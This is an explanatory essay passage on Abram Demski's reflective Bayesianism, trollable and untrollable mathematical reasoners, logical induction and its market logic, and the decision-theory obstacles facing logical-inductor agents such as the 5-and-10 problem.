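Even if no Dutch book compels Bayesian updating, a reasoner might have other grounds for trusting it. *Reflective Bayesianism* examines what those grounds could be. Demski distinguishes simple belief in a theory, which means reasoning as the theory prescribes, from reflective belief, which means accepting whatever would justify reasoning that way. Reflective belief can include claims that the theory itself does not imply. For example, if the axioms of set theory are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from the axioms alone, yet people who use them believe that they are consistent and would otherwise stop using them. Similarly, the rules that a simple Bayesian follows do not imply that following them is a good way to reason. Demski finds five background assumptions that would help to justify these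 rules.

One claim is that "my prior is best", where a prior is the set of credences a reasoner has before observing anything. Demski replies that you can think someone else knows more than you without knowing what they believe. You can also trust a calculation in this way. If a task involves the factors of a large number, a reasoner can sensibly prefer the output of an accurate factoring program to its own guesses.

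The factoring program is also a counterexample for a more cautious Bayesian, who might accept this but insist that only observation, and not thinking alone, can improve credences. Running the program requires no new observation. Demski sees no way to justify the assumption that only observation helps, except for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

Realizability is the assumption that the true description of the world is among the reasoner's hypotheses. If it held, a reasoner that became confident enough of the true hypothesis would make optimal decisions. But an embedded agent can't hold a complete description of a world that includes itself and others like it. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski illustrates this with two ideal reasoners playing rock-paper-scissors. If each could perfectly predict the other, each would choose the move that beats the other's, but they can't both win.

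A weaker assumption is that one hypothesis is best, even if none is true. The players could each treat the other's moves as random, giving each move a 1/3 chance, and do as well as possible. Demski considers this assumption much more plausible than realizability, but the coin example below shows how it can fail.

The last assumption is "I am calibrated, or can easily become calibrated". This is weaker than assuming that one has a true hypothesis. If a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, a reasoner that always gives credence 1/2 to the next digit being 1 is calibrated, even though it misses the pattern. A reasoner that always gives credence 1/3 is not calibrated, but it could notice from its record that 1/3 was too low and raise it. However, that correction may be a non-Bayesian change, and in general calibration can take a lot of computation.

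Demski thinks these assumptions influenced people in the background, partly because authors stated them as technical conditions and later summaries left them out. He does not claim that anyone explicitly believes all of them.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Demski's favorite counterexample to the assumption of a best hypothesis is a Bayesian watching a series of fair coin tosses. The Bayesian has two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and gives each credence 1/2.

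Heads is twice as likely on the 2/3 hypothesis as on the 1/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them. If heads is ahead by k tosses, the odds are 2^k to 1. With a fair coin, the lead is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, both credences are back at 1/2, and the next toss moves one to 2/3 and the other to 1/3, so neither credence ever converges.

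The swings are also much larger than this. A random walk reaches every whole number infinitely often, and a lead of ten gives odds of 1,024 to 1, so the Bayesian will be over 99.9% sure of each hypothesis in turn, infinitely many times. After 10,000 tosses, one side is more likely than not to be ahead by at least 50, which gives odds of more than a quadrillion to one in favor of a false hypothesis.

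When the Bayesian is nearly certain of the 2/3 hypothesis, it will pay about 67 cents for a share that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. The share is worth 50 cents on average, so the Bayesian loses an average of about 17 cents per share. If it had kept its credences in the two hypotheses at 1/2 each, it would have priced the share at 50 cents. A reasoner that noticed its confidence repeatedly rising and collapsing would have good reason to return its credences to 1/2, even though this is a non-Bayesian change. Adding "the coin is fair" to its hypotheses would be better still, but Bayesian updating has no rule for adding a hypothesis.

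In Demski's dialogue, the classical Bayesian replies that its prior gave no credence to a fair coin, so it doesn't mind behaving badly in a world it is certain it isn't in. This is consistent, but a poor defense for any reasoner whose hypotheses can't include the real world. A better reply is to choose a prior that covers more possibilities. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, converges on the bias of any coin whose tosses are independent. Jeffrey's character then proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, which makes the rule's prediction swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The Bayesian can add this pattern to the prior, but Jeffrey can then invent another, and Demski isn't sure who would win.

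A reader also asked whether convergence would still fail if the true chance of heads were 0.500001. The Bayesian would then settle on the 2/3 hypothesis, because heads would eventually stay ahead of tails, so the coin example depends on an exact tie. Demski answered that his main concern was an adversary who exploits the reasoner, and that the problem is severe in mathematics even without an adversary.

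### Steering a Bayesian with true proofs

The mathematical version needs no tie. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation from 2018, explains how someone can push a Bayesian's credence in an unsettled sentence up and down at will by showing it only correct proofs. The argument is in his essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, where he credits the simplest version mainly to Garrabrant. The argument applies to any reasoner whose credences can be computed by a program, respect "and", "or" and "not", and are never 0 for a theorem.

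1. Take a sentence x with a credence between 0 and 1. Some theorem t must have a credence of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise a program could separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones by checking which have a credence above 1/2 given x, and no program can do this.
2. Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t". The adversary shows the reasoner a proof of it.
3. The reasoner updates by eliminating the cases in which x is true and t is false. This removes at least half of its credence in x and none of its credence in "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half.
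4. The new credences are still computable, so the adversary can find another theorem and repeat the trick. Ten rounds cut the odds by a factor of at least 1,024. Applying the same method to "not x" drives the credence in x back up.

Suppose the credence in x is 0.5 and the credence in t given x is 0.4. The reasoner then has 0.2 on "x and t", 0.3 on "x and not t" and 0.5 on "not x". Learning that x implies t rules out "x and not t", which lowers the credence in x to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Demski compares this to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, that the axiom of choice lets one cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. People may reasonably trust the axiom less after learning that it implies something so strange. But there are always more strange consequences to find, both of a claim and of its negation. Demski worries less about malicious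 adversaries than about reasoners who mislead themselves through the order in which they happen to look for proofs.

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that blocks the trick. The reasoner imagines true sentences arriving one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence S a positive probability μ(S). The process skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner's credence in S is the probability that S appears in the sequence. When it sees a proof of a sentence, it updates on the fact that the sentence came next, not just that it is true.

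Until the announcements settle S, the next draw could be S or "not S", so the credence in S can't fall below μ(S) or rise above 1 − μ(not S), whatever proofs an adversary shows. The credence also converges. If S is never settled, some finite collection of unsettled sentences is large enough that, after enough announcements, the imagined draws almost always decide S before they reach any new sentence outside the collection. A finite collection has only finitely many logical relations to discover, and after the last announcement about them, later ones can hardly affect S.

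These limits are weak for most sentences. A commenter on the illustrated version observed that the values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a lower limit above 0.01. An adversary may still be able to move the credence in nearly all the others back and forth between nearly 0 and nearly 1, though not forever.

Eisenstat's reasoner is a Bayesian, so the argument about proofs shows only that a computable Bayesian has to update on more than the truth of what it learns, not that Bayesian updating is incompatible with convergence. The drawback of Eisenstat's method is that the reasoner always expects later announcements to come from the same fixed distribution, so however many theorems of one kind it sees, it never learns that this kind keeps turning up. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the construction with other quick checks for contradictions,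 such as one that enforces trust in a particular program's output. In the comments on *Radical Probabilism*, Demski called the original construction "a pretty dumb prior" and argued that any prior that avoids the convergence problem will be similarly dumb, though, speaking as the classical Bayesian from his dialogue, he still held out some hope for a fully Bayesian treatment.

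## What logical induction changes for an agent inside its world

### Traders as partial hypotheses

A logical inductor can detect that theorems of a certain kind keep turning up, which Eisenstat's Bayesian reasoner can't do. Some trader specializes in such theorems, profits from them and pushes up the price of the next one. Traders play the role that hypotheses play for a Bayesian, but a trader can bet on just a few sentences. For example, the trader that compares A with "not not A" doesn't estimate whether A is true. A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to everything the reasoner might observe, because the reasoner needs that number in order to update.

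Demski explained in February 2018 why a Bayesian treatment of logic seemed to need two kinds of update. One is ordinary updating on observations, and the other improves the prior as further checking uncovers logical relations it missed. Treating each proof as another observation would avoid the second kind, but any computable prior that respects "and", "or" and "not" gives probability 0 to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. As proofs accumulate, the reasoner therefore moves towards a case it ruled out from the start, and its credences may never settle.

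Logical induction uses a single procedure to learn from both observation and computation. The daily list of established sentences can include camera readings as well as theorems, and the day's prices depend on that list and on the traders, whose strategies can change as they calculate for longer. The problem of zero credence also disappears in the limit. If a program can list the axioms of a theory, and the theory is consistent with everything the deductive process will ever prove, then by Theorem 4.6.3 the limiting credence in the first n axioms taken together stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

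Scoring a hypothesis that keeps changing its predictions is harder than scoring a fixed one. Demski's solution is to give a trader credit only for moving prices in the right direction early. By the prime number theorem, about one in 230 of the whole numbers around 10^100 is prime. If shares in "N is prime" cost 1 cent for these numbers before anyone has had time to test them, a trader who knows the theorem can sell them at an average profit of more than half a cent. But if the market already prices the shares at zero for even numbers and 1/115 of a dollar for odd ones, the same trader would lose money by pushing the price for odd numbers down to 1/230 of a dollar.

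Because logical induction rewards speed, it also explains a kind of progress that is awkward for a Bayesian to describe. The Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, count the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets so that they match. The definition already predicts every term with certainty, yet mathematicians value the formula (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!). A trader that uses the formula can price the 50th term long before a trader that counts arrangements one by one.

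The same rule has a drawback, known as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it. A Bayesian who thinks of a new theory late can still work out how well it would have predicted the old facts, but a new trader can't profit from them, because shares in them already cost $1. Demski sees some sense in this, since the old facts may have biased the search for a theory, but he doesn't think they should be excluded altogether. He credits Eisenstat with a way around the problem, though he calls the account of it "terribly informal". A trader can bet in advance on a method, such as preferring the simplest theory that fits all the facts so far. If the method has done well, its backers will support a new theory as soon as the method produces it.

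### Sentences about the reasoner's own credences

An embedded agent has beliefs about itself. Suppose that a sentence X is equivalent to "my credence in X is below 0.5", and that a coherent reasoner knows its own credences exactly. Then no credence in X is acceptable. If the reasoner's credence is below 0.5, it knows that X is true and should assign it 1. If its credence is 0.5 or more, it knows that X is false and should assign it 0.

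A logical inductor can price a new sentence of this kind every day, as in the earlier example "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders can profit by buying below 50 cents and selling above it, so the price has to approach 50 cents. Theorem 4.11.2 generalizes this to any fraction p between 0 and 1. If the nth sentence is provably equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", its price on day n approaches p as n grows.

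When p is 0.8, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. To the traders, a price below 80 cents looks about 80% likely, since they would buy if it looked more likely and sell if it looked less likely. Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that your credence in this same claim will be under 80% at ten tomorrow morning. If you became sure the claim was true, your credence would be over 80%, which would make the claim false. Becoming sure that it was false would likewise make it true.

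The inductor avoids the contradiction by not knowing its own credences exactly. Theorem 4.11.1 guarantees that it learns to recognize whether a price lies inside a given range, except when the price is within a small margin of either end. The margin can shrink towards zero as the days pass, but it is still above zero on any given day, and the paradoxical prices fall within it. This is a small limitation for an embedded agent, which could hardly expect to measure its own state with perfect precision.

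### Trust in later beliefs

A reasoner's credence today should equal the average credence it expects to have tomorrow, and by Theorem 4.12.2 a logical inductor comes to satisfy this condition even for days far in the future. But this is a weak form of trust, because a reasoner can satisfy the condition and still have no reason to consult its later opinion. This happens if, for example, it has credence 0.5 in a sentence and expects a coin toss to decide whether it moves to 0.9 or 0.1.

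The self-trust theorem, 4.12.4, rules this out in the long run. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that its later credence in a sentence will be above p, its credence in the sentence on that supposition is at least about p. The exact statement uses a number s, which is 0 if the later credence is at most p, rises steadily as the credence climbs above p, and reaches 1 at a slightly higher credence. If E stands for what the inductor expects on day n, and T is 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false, then

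E(T × s) ≥ p × E(s),

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. For example, an inductor might give credence 1/10 to a far digit of pi being 7. On the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of this, it should already give the claim a credence of about 0.95 or higher.

A classical Bayesian also trusts its later credences, but only because they will be its present ones updated on new observations. A reasoner that improves by thinking needs further grounds for this trust, since it can't predict what it will conclude. Self-trust gives it a reason to delay a decision while a calculation runs.

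Because s rises gradually, the theorem allows one sensible exception. Take the sentence "my credence in this sentence next week will be below 0.5". If next week's credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the inductor should give it a credence near 0. With a sharp cutoff, the theorem would instead require a credence of at least 0.5.

The later credences in the theorem are also those the same program will compute. The theorem therefore doesn't justify trusting later beliefs when someone might alter a machine's memory, or when a person is about to take the belief-changing pill that Demski's radical probabilist refuses.

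### Evidence and logic inside the market

In one 2025 essay on judgement, part of the series *Implications of Logical Induction*, Demski extends these ideas and blurs the distinction between predictions and evidence. He treats the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money, which buys every proved sentence until its price is $1. This doesn't flood the market with money, because the trader never reverses a bet. Its purchases only move money from those who bet against the sentence to those who bet on it.

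Other traders can then supply weaker evidence. An "Occam trader" buys simple sentences because they are simple, whether or not it will profit. Anyone who puts some trust in simplicity can treat its purchases as partial evidence, like a glimpse in a dim hallway that leaves someone 70% sure that a scarf is red. Demski thinks philosophical intuitions work the same way, since they count for or against a theory but other intuitions can overturn them. A reader objected that proofs settle the bets in mathematics and nothing comparable does so in philosophy, so people who start from different intuitions may never agree, even on questions that seem to have objective answers. This is a good objection, because the theorems about logical inductors guarantee accuracy only relative to a deductive process, and philosophy has no agreed equivalent.

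Demski also questions the market's reliance on classical logic. The plausible worlds that determine a trader's worth obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not", so traders profit from enforcing those rules. In *Market Logic I* (November 2025), he concludes that logical induction is no evidence for classical logic or classical probability, which he calls "baked-in assumptions". This makes the theorem that a logical inductor's credences are coherent in the limit less significant. Demski reports that Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that either a sentence or its negation must hold. In that version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1.

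Demski starts with goods that cost between $0 and $1, without assuming that they stand for sentences, and looks for trades that are safe however prices move. A share in "rain and cloud tomorrow" can never be worth more than a share in "rain tomorrow", so swapping the first for the second can't lose money. Such safe swaps correspond to implications. A dollar, the most any good can be worth, corresponds to "true". In *Market Logic II*, a contract that never pays corresponds to "false". Someone who bets against a good G must set aside a dollar as security, so the whole position is worth $1 − G, which corresponds to "not G". Betting against that position is worth $1 − ($1 − G), or G again, so two negations cancel.

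Demski writes in the sequel, *Market Truth*, that the resulting system is Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If A is true to degree 0.4, "not A" is true to degree 0.6. Under one of the logic's two versions of "or", "A or not A" is only as true as its truer half, so it also has degree 0.6, whereas in classical logic it is always true. The sentence "this sentence is false" gets degree 1/2, the only number that equals 1 minus itself. Demski and a co-author had already argued that this logic suits a theory of truth in which sentences can refer to themselves, and Demski regards the market as independent support.

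That support is tentative. Demski wrote *Market Logic I* in a hurry and says he hasn't defined everything in it. The logic also depends on which contracts the market offers. Demski assumes a market-maker that helps with every trade it can make without risk, and a defender of classical logic could ask why this assumption is better than the one it replaces.

### From belief to action

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act. One natural way to turn it into an agent is to have it estimate what it would receive from each option and take the best one. LessWrong's reference entry *5-and-10* describes how this can fail. An agent that wants money must choose between $5 and $10. It supposes that it takes the $5, reasons that $5 must be more than $10 because it always takes the larger sum, and so takes the $5.

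In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant sets up the same choice for an agent that uses a logical inductor. The agent is not guaranteed to end up always taking the $10. Suppose the price of "I take $10" is 1 cent and the price of "I take $10 and receive nothing" is 0.9 cents. The agent's credence that it would receive nothing if it took the $10 is then 0.9 ÷ 1, or 90%. Its expected payment from taking the $10 is only $1, so it takes the $5.

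A trader can support these prices for free. It buys one share in "I take $10 and receive nothing" for 0.9 cents and sells nine-tenths of a share in "I take $10", also for 0.9 cents. When the agent takes the $5, neither sentence is true and the trader breaks even. The trader would lose money only if the agent took the $10, and the trader's bets discourage that. Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable".

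"I take $10 and receive nothing" is refutable, so its price must approach zero. But if the agent keeps taking the $5, the price of "I take $10" also approaches zero. The agent's choice depends on the ratio of the two prices, which can stay at 0.9 even as both fall. The algorithm gives earlier traders more weight, so if the pessimistic trader comes early enough, the agent can go on taking the $5 forever.

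One remedy, the "chicken rule", is to make the agent take any option that it becomes too sure it won't take. Some bets about the $10 would then be settled, and the pessimistic trader would lose. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay replied that agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will stop, don't need the rule. On this view, the problem comes from approximating such an ideal agent. An embedded agent can only approximate one, so it still has the problem.

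Garrabrant's second obstacle is that an agent can't be "updateless" about computations, meaning that it can't make the choice it would have wanted to make before learning their results. Suppose someone will ask you for $100 if a distant digit of pi is even. If it is odd, they will pay you $10,000, provided they predict that you would have paid had it been even. Before calculating the digit, you would want to be someone who pays, since this is worth $4,950 on average. Once you know the digit is even, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. An agent can settle in advance what it will do for each result of a coin toss, but it is hard to separate the result of a calculation from everything else the agent has learned by thinking, including what it needed to understand the offer.

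In September 2026, the researcher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez interpreted the first obstacle differently. If the order of the traders makes an agent take the $5, one can say that the agent strongly prefers $5 and that a utility function ranking $10 higher describes it wrongly. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the $10 can change the order. More broadly, Vazquez Nuñez hopes that the order, which the criterion does not specify, could explain how equally rational agents come to have different characters.

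A reviewer worried that this recognizes only the preferences that an agent's choices reveal. Vazquez Nuñez replied that if preferences are just a device for predicting actions, an agent has no other preferences. But the agent in Garrabrant's example takes the $5 because of a false belief about what would happen if it took the $10. If we corrected that belief and left the rest of the program unchanged, it would take the $10. An agent that really preferred $5 would not change its choice. If we count the error as a preference, we can't say that the agent has made a mistake, and a theory of rational action is meant to let us say that.

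Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer avoid the problem by judging hypotheses on decisions from the start. In their theory of bounded inductive rationality, published in 2023, an agent faces a long series of choices, and each hypothesis supplies a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. The agent may keep ignoring a hypothesis whose promised rewards are higher than the agent expects only if it has tested the hypothesis and the actual rewards fell short.

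An auction can meet both demands. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 can bid almost $10 and still profit, while one that recommends the $5 runs out of money if it keeps bidding more than $5. A hypothesis that predicts no reward for taking the $10 has no influence, because hypotheses can only make promises about the option they recommend. The auction can also stop running a hypothesis that has run out of money, although a small allowance lets it bid again later, whereas the logical induction algorithm never drops a trader for running out of money.

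The agent gives up some completeness as an account of belief, since it estimates the rewards of its choices but doesn't have credences in every sentence. Its guarantees are also only about averages over an endless series of decisions. If a program can efficiently pick out an option that always pays at least $10, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least about $10, but it may take the $5 many times along the way. The theory guarantees nothing about a decision that comes only once, or one in which a failed test would destroy the agent.
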